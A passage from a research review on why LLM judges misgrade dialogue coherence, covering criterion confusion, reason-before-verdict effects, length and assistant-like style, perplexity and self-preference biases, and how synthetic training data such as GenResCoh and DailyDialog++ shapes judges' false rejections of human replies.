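In one example, a man called Brian prefers other brands to Apple in the source, but thinks Apple is best in the damaged summary. The summary is wrong, but its sentences still fit together, which is what coherence meant in this test. The judge still took almost three points off for the conflict, and barely lowered the score when the sentences were in the wrong order. GPT-4 detected more of the intended faults but was even worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for grading, did worst overall.

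More detailed definitions barely changed the scores. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly but inconsistently. The confusion persisted even when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, so they concluded that these models are probably sensitive to grammar and contradiction by default when evaluating any text.

These results support only part of the explanation for false rejections in dialogue. A judge is right to penalise a reply that contradicts its context, because a contradiction is a coherence fault. It is wrong to do so when the contradiction is only apparent, as when it takes a joke literally. If an apparent conflict can lower a text's score by nearly three points out of five, a judge that misreads a joke this way will probably reject it outright.

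Missing information, the closest thing in the study to an unhelpful reply, hardly lowered coherence scores. It hardly lowered informativeness scores either, so the judge may not have detected the omissions. An unanswered question is much easier to detect than a missing sentence in a summary. Still, the study gives stronger evidence that judges penalize supposed contradictions too heavily than that they lower coherence scores for unhelpfulness.

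Later work suggests that judges vary in how much they mix criteria. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that models tend to give similar scores for different qualities even when some are clearly weaker. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in twelve judges of student essays. After allowing for overall quality, the correlation between each judge's scores for different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it ranged from about zero in one group to 0.26 in another, so at least one group of people mixed criteria as much as the average judge did.

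Two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, did better on summaries. They separated four criteria about as sharply as human experts did, though they grouped them differently (*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, 2026). The experts tended to give similar scores for coherence and relevance, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 between the two sets of scores, so some overlap between these qualities is normal even for careful raters.

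A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change with the others it assesses at the same time, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. This might affect verdicts from the TopicalChat prompts, which ask for five ratings at once, but not those from ECoh, which answers a single question.

A judge's overall verdict may also depend on things outside the rubric. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's own scores for the separate criteria could explain 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts, but the figure was only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With a judge like this DeepSeek model, a careful definition of coherence gives little assurance about what the verdict reflects.

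### Writing the reason before the verdict

A judge that writes its reason first can talk itself into a false rejection. Once it has written "The response contradicts", the likeliest continuation names a contradiction, whether or not one exists, and the likeliest verdict after that is No. The probability of a No is the sum over all the reasons r that the judge might write:

P(No) = Σ P(r) × P(No | r).

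Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge grading a joke falsely reports a contradiction in 30% of its attempts, and answers No in 95% of those. In the other 70% of attempts, it answers No only 10% of the time. It will then reject the joke in 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10, or about 36%, of all attempts, and most of those rejections will follow a false report of a contradiction. If the judge runs only once and happens to report a contradiction, it is unlikely to accept the joke.

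The model may instead already be likely to answer No when it starts writing, and the contradiction may be only plausible text to put before the verdict. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could have the same judge grade the same human replies with the verdict first and then with the reason first, and compare the false rejections. Existing tests of explanation order measured other things.

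Hu and colleagues compared three formats for GPT-3.5 on news summaries. The figures are correlations with expert ratings:

| Format | Coherence | Average of four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Writing the analysis before the score worked best, so giving a reason first is not harmful in general. But scoring first and explaining afterwards also beat giving the score alone. An explanation written after the score can't influence it, so part of the gain can't come from reasoning. The best results also relied on sampling several analyses. When the researchers set the model to always choose the most likely next word, the average for the analysis-first format fell to 0.43. Averaging several answers reduces the effect of a single bad reason, which a judge that gives only one answer can't do.

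Hu and colleagues also read some of the analyses and found that GPT-3.5 had written about qualities it had not been asked about. The analyses are therefore one way that a reply's helpfulness could affect the judgment of its coherence.

Arai and Ren found that requiring models to write a justification before choosing an answer made almost no difference to how well they understood indirect meaning. The twelve models averaged 60% with or without it, though GPT-5 Mini gained six points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost three. Writing out its reasoning apparently doesn't often help a model find a meaning it would otherwise miss.

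Choi and colleagues also tried adding a request for reasoning to their detailed prompt. Coherence ratings were then steadier for two of the seven judges, less steady for four and equally steady for one. The new prompt also changed the coherence scale from three points to five, so the reasoning may not have caused all of the change.

### Misunderstandings written by a model

One way to separate a reply's content from its human style is to have a model write the awkward turns. *CoPrUS* (Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig, 2024) did this for a different purpose, to make the conversations in MultiWOZ more realistic. MultiWOZ is a large dataset in which crowd workers make bookings and play the booking system, and the paper found that its conversations almost never go wrong. Steindl and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B add moments in which the user misunderstands something, fails to understand it or asks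 a loosely related question. In their example of a loosely related question, a shop proposes a delivery date for a game, and the customer ordering it asks, "Have you ever played the game?" They class this as a breach of Grice's maxim of relevance but acknowledge that most people wouldn't call it an error.

Llama also generated a reply from the booking system to repair each misunderstanding. Prometheus 2, a newer version of the grading model that Hu and colleagues tested, then scored every turn from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. As a check, volunteers rated 100 of the turns under nearly the same instructions. Prometheus 2's second most common score was 1, which the volunteers never gave. Its average score was 3.18, compared with 3.83 for the volunteers.

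Since a model wrote all the turns, human style can't explain the judge's low scores. The scores also don't show that the judge objected to the content. Steindl and colleagues chose the sample so that the judge had rejected half of it, which guaranteed plenty of low scores. The rubric covered how realistic a turn was and how well it followed the instructions for writing it. Those instructions included rules such as keeping the turn short and avoiding emojis, so a turn could fail for reasons unrelated to coherence.

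The judge's scores also differed more from the volunteers' on repairs, the turns in which an assistant tries to clear up the confusion. The judge averaged 3.12 on these and the volunteers 4.20, compared with 3.24 and 3.46 on the users' misunderstandings and stray questions. Steindl and colleagues mention the scores of 1 to explain the larger gap, so those scores probably fell mainly on repairs. A judge biased against unhelpful replies should have scored repairs highest.

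The published error rates suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judge's verdicts may be unrelated to people's. The rates appear to be shares of the whole sample, since each one corresponds to a whole number of turns. If so, the volunteers accepted 33 of the 50 turns that the judge had rejected and 32 of the 50 that it had passed. That gives a kappa of about −0.02, which is no better than chance agreement. Steindl and colleagues considered the agreement good enough for their purpose because the judge passed few turns that people would have rejected. But a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's will reject many acceptable turns of every kind, even if it has no bias against misunderstandings.

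## How length and assistant-like style affect the verdict

A judge may also reject a reply because of its form. Someone explaining a missed call might type "phone died lol". A chatbot playing the same person might write, "I'm so sorry I missed your call! My phone ran out of battery." Both give the same excuse, but the second is longer, more polite and more explicit about the missed call. Chatbots learn this long, explicit and cooperative style, called *assistant-like style*, in training. A judge that treats it as a sign of quality could accept the second reply and reject the first.

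### How people's turns differ from models' turns

The fairest comparisons give people and models the same context. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared 199 turns by people managing design meetings with turns that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated from the same contexts. The human turns averaged 23.5 words and the model's 38.5. The human turns also contained more hedges and expressions of empathy, and a program that measured similarity in meaning placed them further from the context than the model's turns. A judge that relied on such similarity would find the human turns less connected to the conversation, though the study did not test judges.

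The gap is wider when a model plays a user with a practical goal. In *AutoSim* (2026), real users of a conversational search system averaged 12.8 words per message, while a model playing a search user averaged 37.5. Even when the model was told to be terse or shown real terse messages, a program trained to tell its messages from real users' scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the customer-service conversations of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3% of human turns were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The difference is far larger in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), where chatbots' replies averaged 1,008 words and people's 63, but much of it probably comes from the task, because the chatbots were assisting users while the people were chatting as equals.

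Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) mentioned length, typos, slang and politeness when they explained how they had identified artificial conversations. But extra length doesn't always make a turn look artificial. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues told models playing users to write one or two short sentences. In languages other than Chinese, these turns averaged 23.4 words, about twice the average of 11.3 in DailyDialog, a collection of human-written everyday conversations. Annotators still gave the turns 4 or 5 out of 5 for human-likeness in 98% of the conversations they checked.

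People also write differently depending on who is reading. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, but no higher for explicitness. A judge that penalises rough wording might therefore rate human turns from chatbot conversations lower than turns from conversations between people.

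### Familiarity and perplexity

Models playing users also tend to write predictable turns, according to the review of earlier work in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). This could matter because a judge also works by predicting text. On the *familiarity* account, a judge rates text higher when it assigns that text a high probability, and rates human replies lower because they are harder for it to predict.

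Researchers measure familiarity with *perplexity*. For a reply y of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context c, the perplexity is

PPL(y | c) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | c, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more familiar text.

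Perplexity doesn't penalise short replies as such, but one unexpected word raises it much more in a short reply than in a long one. Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. If the last token is instead a slang word with probability 0.0025, the perplexity rises to 10. In a 40-token reply that also started at 3.2, making one token a hundred times less likely would raise the perplexity only to about 3.5.

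Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested the familiarity account on machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. GPT-4 and human experts rated the summaries, and an older OpenAI model supplied the perplexities because GPT-4's own probabilities were unavailable. The table gives the average perplexity of the summaries at each coherence rating:

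| Coherence rating | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 1 | no summaries | 7.03 |

Between ratings of 2 and 5, the average perplexity of the summaries falls by 2.81 when GPT-4 does the rating and by only 0.44 when the experts do. Familiar summaries may be better, which would explain the experts' trend, but quality as the experts saw it can't account for most of GPT-4's preference. GPT-4 also gave lower coherence ratings to summaries of unfamiliar articles, and the experts did not. The equivalent in dialogue would be an unusual context that lowers the grade of any reply to it.

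*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used data closer to conversation. It drew on 33,000 exchanges from Chatbot Arena, where a person puts a question to two models and chooses the better answer. The researchers had models judge the same pairs and compared the models' choices with people's. Four of the six open judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in an additional test. The four judges' preference for lower perplexity was about as strong for other models' answers as for their own.

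Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest preference for its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see physical objects. The human preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. The researchers found that such disagreements were often about style rather than clear factual errors.

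Later work suggests that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve judges decide whether answers met specific yes-or-no requirements. They calculated how many times more often each judge wrongly passed its own failing answers than those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers of similar perplexity.

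In the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the nine open judges had a ratio of 0.94 for following instructions, 1.03 for medical chat and 1.48 for programming. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all the self-preference in the first two tasks, but not in programming. The test is rough because answers in the same quarter still differ in perplexity, and the estimates for less familiar answers are too imprecise to be useful. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the style of the response and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training as other influences on self-preference.

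None of these studies had judges grade human replies for coherence. Familiarity would explain false rejections only if acceptable human replies are less predictable to judges than model-written ones, and judges mark them incoherent for that reason. Both conditions are plausible, but these experiments did not test them.

### The preference for GPT-5.1 in group chats

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about style in social conversation. In the study, six models wrote group chats between three characters on ten topics, such as planning a heist or telling embarrassing stories. One model wrote all the turns in each chat, with instructions to keep each to 20 words and to use fillers, pauses and slang where appropriate.

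Eight graduate students compared pairs of chats without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, they chose the more natural chat, the more engaging one and the one they preferred overall, or called a tie. Three LLM judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, judged the same three things. The LLMs' prompt told them to ignore length and to consider a tie when the chats were close in quality.

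The kappas for overall preference, across 319 comparisons, were:

| Graders | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.29 |
| People and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 |
| People and GPT-5.2 | 0.14 |
| People and Llama 3.3 | 0.11 |
| Two judges (average) | 0.68 |

The judges agreed with one another far more than with people. People called a tie in 21% of comparisons, while two of the judges never did and the third almost never did. The judges' raw agreement with people was 46–49%, slightly better than chance, which is consistent with their kappas. Samanta and colleagues describe this agreement as no better than chance, but a judge that never called a tie and chose randomly between the other two options would have matched people only about 40% of the time. The human ratings were also a weak standard, since two people often disagreed. The 319 comparisons probably include repeated ratings, because six models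 and ten topics make only 150 distinct pairs of chats.

The judges' favourite was clear. The table shows how often each model's chats won, alongside the average length of its turns:

| Model that wrote the chat | Tokens per turn | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.0 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
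| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 17.9 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

Samanta and colleagues fitted a straight line relating models' win rates to their turn lengths. Length accounted for 51% to 94% of the variation in win rates, depending on the judge. The published figures imply that each extra token per turn was associated with a win rate 5 to 6 percentage points higher among LLM judges, but only 1.6 points higher among people.

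With only six models, though, one model can change the result. Without GPT-5.1, length would account for only about 18% of the variation when Gemini 3 Flash is the judge. Gemini 3 Flash also gave far fewer wins to GPT-OSS than to Gemini 3 Pro, although GPT-OSS wrote slightly longer turns. A bias toward models from the judge's own family may explain that gap, but it can't explain why the Gemini and Llama judges also ranked GPT-5.1 first.

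To test whether GPT-5.1's style was responsible, the researchers generated chats with two Llama speakers and one GPT-5.1 speaker. On all ten topics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash preferred these mixed chats to all-Llama ones, and all-GPT-5.1 chats to the mixed ones. Human raters chose the mixed chats 37.5% of the time and the all-Llama chats 33.3%, and split evenly between the mixed and all-GPT-5.1 chats. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 24 human ratings for one comparison and 21 for the other, so a moderate human preference could have gone undetected. GPT-5.1 also wrote its character's lines, so the experiment changed content as well as length and tone.

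In another test, Samanta and colleagues shuffled the turns of the GPT-5.1 chats without changing the wording. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both preferred the shuffled chats to unshuffled Qwen chats, 10 to 0. However, Qwen's chats were the ones people liked least, and the researchers did not compare the shuffled chats with the original GPT-5.1 versions. The judges may therefore have detected the disorder and still preferred GPT-5.1's writing to Qwen's.

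The study's main limitation here is that it contained no human-written conversations, because the researchers found no suitable collection of spontaneous group chat. Its judges also chose the better chat rather than deciding whether a reply was coherent. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they graded one at a time. Style may likewise have less influence on a single yes-or-no verdict like ECoh's than on the choices in this study.

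### Faults that judges miss in model-written dialogue

A judge that favours assistant-like style should also be too lenient towards model-written dialogue. The SODA experiment by Mendonça and colleagues in 2024 provides some evidence of this. Human annotators found 12 of the 100 GPT-3.5-written conversations incoherent. With the same guidelines, GPT-4 marked six as incoherent, two of them correctly, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked one, correctly.

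In one conversation, a speaker wants to move back to their home country. When the other person asks what will happen to the two of them, the speaker says that they won't be in different countries, but then invites the other person to visit them in their home country. The annotators marked the conversation incoherent and gave it 2 out of 5 overall, while GPT-4 marked it coherent and gave it 5. Each turn is fluent and considerate, and the contradiction appears only when a reader compares the turns.

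GPT-3.5-Turbo rejected none of the 88 coherent SODA conversations but 39.7% of the acceptable turns on FED. Style may be one reason, since SODA is model-written and FED consists of turns by people and older chatbots. But the judge also graded whole conversations on SODA and single replies on FED. Judges can detect some faults in model-written text. GPT-3.5-Turbo did well on ECoh's synthetic test, but GPT-4 had made the bad replies there incoherent on purpose, which probably made them easier to detect than an accidental contradiction in an otherwise sensible conversation.

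Newer judges still miss many faults. In the latest version of *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, o3 and Kimi K2 Thinking on 600 model-written conversations in six languages. The judges were about as good as human annotators at recognising when a conversation did not have a given fault, but worse at detecting faults that were present. No judge reached an F1 score of 0.4 for detecting a lack of empathy or a lack of common sense. The human annotators did significantly better than the best judge on every fault except uninterpretable replies.

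All of these judges also reported a fair number of faults that the annotators had not found, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked more than 150 of the 600 conversations as incoherent. Judges can therefore wrongly reject model-written dialogue too, which a preference for assistant-like style would not predict.

Some of these disagreements may be matters of opinion. Pairs of annotators agreed about incoherence in 95% of the French conversations but only 68% of the Portuguese ones. Mendonça and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to find conversations with faults, so the benchmark overrepresents faults that a judge can detect. Judges might miss an even larger share of the faults in ordinary model-written dialogue.

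### Separating style from content

Style could explain many of the false rejections on FED, where the older chatbots often wrote as casually as people. A preference for fluent, considerate writing would also help explain why GPT-4 passed the SODA conversation about moving home.

Other errors need an explanation based on content. For example, ECoh rejected the Italian reply about finding shade, but GPT-4 had written that reply, so an unfamiliar human style can't have caused the error.

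The joke about code refactoring fits both explanations. It is short, informal and partly in lower case, but it also leaves the question unanswered. Rewriting it could show which of these features matters. In the table below, the reply at the bottom left is the original and the other three are invented:

| | Casual style | Assistant-like style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | "tidying up code, it still does the same thing" | "Great question! Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does." |
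| Doesn't answer | "good question. I don't even know what I am doing" | "That's a great question! To be honest, I'm not entirely sure what I'm doing myself." |

A judge that rejects both casual replies and accepts the other two is responding to style. If it rejects both replies in the bottom row and accepts those in the top row, it is responding to content. Rejecting only the original would suggest that style and content together cause the rejection. One joke would be weak evidence, so the test would need many replies, with several verdicts on each if the judge's output is partly random.

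Rewriting can also change a reply's meaning. Zhang and Yu had Claude rewrite customers' messages to chatbots in the style of messages to human agents. A model identified what the customers wanted 1.9% less accurately from the rewrites than from the originals. The researchers suspect the rewriting removed or obscured useful details. Human raters would therefore have to grade all four versions as well.

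## What training data teaches a judge about human replies

A fine-tuned judge learns what "incoherent" means from its training examples. If unhelpful or casual replies are mainly used there as bad examples, or are missing altogether, the judge may mark human replies of that kind as incoherent. Mendonça and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened with ECoh, and suggested adding coherent human replies to its training data. No published study appears to have tested this remedy, but experiments with other training sets give some idea of whether it would work.

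### Where good and bad examples come from

Every real conversation supplies good examples of a next turn, but bad examples are harder to find because people seldom write incoherent replies. The easiest way to create them is *random negative sampling*, which pairs a context with a turn from another conversation. For the customer who bought a dress in the wrong size, a random negative might be "I'd like a book about law."

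In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) had people check 500 random negatives. The checkers agreed that 95% were irrelevant. The other 5% happened to fit their new context, so they would teach a judge to reject good replies. This share would have been higher if the researchers hadn't avoided sampling short replies, which can fit almost anywhere.

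With random negatives, people wrote both the good and the bad examples, so a judge can't use human style to tell them apart. It can score well by checking little more than the topic. Sai and colleagues trained DEB, a small judge they built from Google's BERT language model, on random negatives. DEB accepted 87.9% of relevant replies, and it still accepted 60% when the researchers reversed the word order.

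To make the task harder, annotators wrote *adversarial negatives*, which reuse words from the context but don't fit it. In one conversation, a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute and another doubts it. One adversarial negative is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". The table shows how DEB's accuracy depended on the negatives in its training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy on good replies and random negatives | Accuracy on good replies and adversarial negatives |
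|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Adding only 500 adversarial examples to the random negatives raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB caught from 45.6% to 70.9%. With so few, however, DEB became slightly worse at recognising good replies. Training on bad replies that closely resemble good ones can therefore itself cause some false rejections.

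Adversarial negatives are still irrelevant to the conversation, whereas modern chatbots usually stay on topic and, when they fail, usually contradict something. Mendonça and colleagues wanted bad examples with that kind of error, so they had language models write both the good and the bad replies.

### How language models wrote GenResCoh

The resulting dataset, GenResCoh, contains more than 130,000 replies with explanations. Most of the contexts come from a multilingual version of DailyDialog. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a good and a bad reply to each context for training. The researchers used GPT-4 for the test set, partly for quality and partly so that it would not simply resemble the training set.

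The prompt for writing a bad reply specified coherence problems "such as contradictions, logical inconsistencies, etc." and included two examples. In one, a speaker tells someone who looks tan and healthy that they look frail, which is a contradiction. In the other, a speaker asks someone where they would like to go to school. The good reply suggests the east coast, and the bad one is "Do you think that I can get married after school?" The only explanation given is that the bad reply doesn't acknowledge the question. So one of the two examples of incoherence that the models saw was a failure to answer.

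The training replies are also longer than human replies. They averaged 14.7 words in the languages that use the Latin alphabet, while Mendonça and colleagues give averages of 9.4 and 10.7 words for two parts of DailyDialog++, an English dataset of human-written replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo also used a less varied vocabulary, scoring 105 on a standard measure of lexical diversity, compared with 170 and 186 for the human replies and 155 for GPT-4.

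The researchers deliberately chose model-written good replies because they were building a judge for chatbots, which write at greater length than people. So ECoh was fine-tuned on human writing only in the contexts, never in the replies it had to grade. The data also contained no borderline replies, such as the joke about code refactoring, because the researchers thought generating a balanced set of them was unfeasible.

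One expert linguist per language checked 100 of GPT-4's test examples and found more than 97% appropriate, though a rating of "fair" was enough to pass. Mendonça and colleagues report no such check of GPT-3.5-Turbo's training examples. A check matters because the label comes from the instruction given to the model, not from a judgment of the finished reply. If a model told to write an incoherent reply writes one that is merely unfriendly, the dataset still labels it incoherent.

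### Labels that equate coherence with cooperation

Two of the four additional test examples that Mendonça and colleagues print have this problem. In the German one, a passenger on the way to hospital asks the driver what time it is. The good reply gives the time. The bad reply, in translation, is "Oh, I don't have a watch, so I never know what time it is." GPT-4 explained that the bad reply is inconsistent because a driver should have some way of telling the time.

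A driver like this would be unusual, and the reply is unhelpful, but it makes sense. It responds to the question and gives a reason for not knowing, just as "No idea, I always cycle" does.

In the Chinese example, one speaker says they are going to the shop for some fruit. The bad reply is "Why are you just telling me now that you're going to the store?" GPT-4 objected that this introduces confrontation and assumes, without support from the dialogue, that the speaker should have mentioned the trip earlier. But someone who had just come back from the same shop might well say it. People who know each other often refer to expectations that an outsider can't see from the conversation.

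The other two bad replies are much more clearly incoherent. In one, a customer asks for a music box from the 1920s, then says they don't care about music boxes from the 1920s. In the French example, a speaker agrees that eating less meat helps fight cancer and says this is why they now eat more of it.

GPT-4's explanations of the four good replies suggest the same idea of coherence. They praise one reply for answering directly and the other three for showing interest. These qualities suit an assistant or a polite acquaintance, but a reply can lack both and still follow from its context.

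The prompt that produced these labels also produced ECoh's training data, so similar labels probably occur there. ECoh did not learn from these ones, because they belong to the test set, and four examples are too few to show how common the problem is. The test labels also affect what ECoh's high scores on the synthetic test mean, because a judge that accepted the driver's reply would lose marks.

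Even a modest number of such labels could have a strong effect if the good examples are almost always helpful. By Bayes' rule,

P(incoherent | unhelpful) = P(unhelpful | incoherent) × P(incoherent) / P(unhelpful).

Suppose, with invented figures, that half the replies in a training set are incoherent, and that 20% of the incoherent replies are unhelpful but only 2% of the coherent ones are. An unhelpful reply then has a 0.10/0.11, or 91%, chance of being incoherent, so a judge does well during training by rejecting unhelpful replies.

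Suppose the judge grades human conversation in which raters reject 13% of turns as incoherent, as they did on FED. If 30% of the rejected turns and 15% of the accepted ones are unhelpful, only 23% of unhelpful turns are incoherent. A judge that still marked every unhelpful turn as incoherent would be wrong about more than three quarters of them.

### The proposal to add human replies

Mendonça and colleagues suggest taking the coherent human replies from DailyDialog++, Sai and colleagues' extension of DailyDialog. DailyDialog++ has five new relevant replies for each of 19,071 contexts, and five adversarial negatives for each of 11,429. Two or three annotators saw each context, and each wrote one to three replies. Other annotators then checked the replies and corrected them where necessary.

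These replies may not be typical of casual conversation. Sai and colleagues gave annotators strict instructions to avoid short, generic replies such as "Okay" and "Sure", and to write at least eight to ten words. "No idea, I always cycle" would have been too short. The annotators were also continuing other people's conversations, so they had no reason of their own to dodge a question, lose interest or change the subject.

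The valid replies still include some uncooperative ones, such as "That's because you can't do it" and "You don't know that I am a fitness trainer, do you?" after the boast about push-ups. The first is at least as confrontational as the question about the shopping trip, but here it counts as a good example. Adding such replies to the training data would give ECoh some examples of rude or indirect turns that are coherent, though perhaps not enough.

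A more serious problem is that the proposal mentions only coherent human replies. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 coherent and 1,000 incoherent replies, all written by a model, and a researcher adds 300 coherent replies written by people. A judge can then get all 300 right by accepting anything that reads as if a person wrote it, without considering the context.

This shortcut would look like a success on FED, because the judge would stop rejecting good human turns and would agree more often with the raters, who accepted most turns. The flaw would show only when a person wrote something incoherent and the judge accepted it.

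Adding human-written bad replies as well would remove the shortcut, and DailyDialog++ already contains them. They would introduce a smaller problem, because the adversarial negatives average 13.8 words and the relevant replies 10.1, by Sai and colleagues' count. Unless the researcher matched the two groups for length, a judge could learn that longer human replies tend to be bad. Someone would also have to write explanations for all the added replies, since ECoh learns to give a reason before its verdict. If the explanations for human replies were recognisably different in style, the judge could use that style as another shortcut.

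### Whether the synthetic data is to blame

Training on GenResCoh can't be the only cause of the error, because the judges without it wrongly rejected even more replies on FED, although they were also stricter in general.

A fairer comparison is between each ECoh model and the Qwen model of the same size from which it started. The table shows their correlations with people's relevance ratings on FED:

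| Size | Qwen1.5-Chat | ECoh, English version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | .05 | .22 |
| 1.8 billion | .27 | .29 |
| 4 billion | .16 | .24 |

Fine-tuning on model-written replies brought all three models somewhat closer to people's ratings. But it could also have made them harsher specifically towards unhelpful replies, and an overall correlation wouldn't show that. A confusion matrix for the original 1.8-billion-parameter model would help check this, but Mendonça and colleagues published one only for the 7-billion-parameter version.

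Qwen's developers had already trained the original models to be useful chatbots, and that training could itself teach a model to associate good replies with helpful ones. GenResCoh might then reinforce an existing preference.

Judges without special training don't mark down all human writing. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), the judge consistently preferred human-authored replies to model-written ones. The role-plays were designed for training people and required speakers to use supplied knowledge, and the model's replies got worse as the conversations went on. The human replies were probably purposeful and informative, so the result fits a bias against unhelpful replies better than a bias against everything people write.

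### Judges trained on human-written replies

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SLIDE*, came closest to testing the remedy. They trained DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on DailyDialog++. Each training example consisted of a context c, a relevant reply p and an adversarial negative a. DistilBERT turns each of these into a list of numbers, and training reduces the penalty

L = max(d(c, p) − d(c, a) + m, 0),

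where d is the distance between two such lists and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.2, a good reply at distance 0.4 and a bad one at 0.9 give no penalty. If the bad reply is at 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes the two apart. Because people wrote both replies, human style can't separate them.

The researchers then compared this small judge with three prompted models on DailyDialog++ replies. The error rates below follow from their published accuracies:

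| Judge | Good replies that it rejects | Adversarial negatives that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 19.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini | 19.4% | 4.9% |
| DistilBERT, trained on DailyDialog++ | 8.2% | 9.7% |

GPT-3.5 wrongly rejects replies in DailyDialog++ at almost the same rate as in FED. People wrote all the DailyDialog++ replies, while the published FED counts mix people's turns with those of old chatbots. This result is therefore better evidence than the ECoh study that a prompted judge rejects many valid human replies. The replies count as valid because DailyDialog++ annotators approved them, though no panel rated their coherence.

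DistilBERT accepted about as many bad replies as GPT-3.5 but rejected only a fifth as many good ones, so it was better at the task, not just more lenient. It also rejected fewer good replies than GPT-4, but accepted nearly four times as many bad ones.

One example resembles the replies that ECoh got wrong. A speaker explains that the Dragon Boat Festival falls on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month, and the reply is "I did not hear about that." People rated this reply 4.7 out of 5 on average across four qualities, including coherence. Two methods of prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced scores between 2.25 and 2.75. The trained DistilBERT judge gave it at least 4.6.

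Several things besides the human training data could have contributed to DistilBERT's advantage. The same annotators, following the same instructions, wrote both its training replies and the test replies. The prompted models had only five examples, and in two of them the reply labeled good just repeats an earlier line. Their prompt also described bad replies as sharing many words with the context, which may have led them to reject good replies that did the same.

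DistilBERT's errors also depended on the scoring rule. It rejected 16.8% of good replies when it used only its classifier's probability. Adding the distance between context and reply to the score cut this to 8.2%, but DistilBERT then accepted somewhat more bad replies. Zhao and colleagues did not train a version on model-written replies and test it on human ones, which is the comparison needed to evaluate the remedy.

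DailyDialog++ can have the same labelling problem as GenResCoh. In one conversation, two people argue about getting a pet, and one asks who will look after it. The adversarial negative is "Will you look after me once I get old?" Raters gave this 2 out of 5, but some readers would take it as a pointed joke. An annotator trying to write an irrelevant reply with words from the context can end up writing a pun.

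Larger models also benefit from human-written examples. In *xDial-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several open models on conversations between people, machine-translated into nine other languages. The training data included both real next turns and automatically created negative examples. Across twelve datasets and ten languages, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2-7B's average correlation with people's relevance ratings from .064 to .465, and Alpaca-7B's from .218 to .412. ChatGPT's correlation was .424 without fine-tuning.

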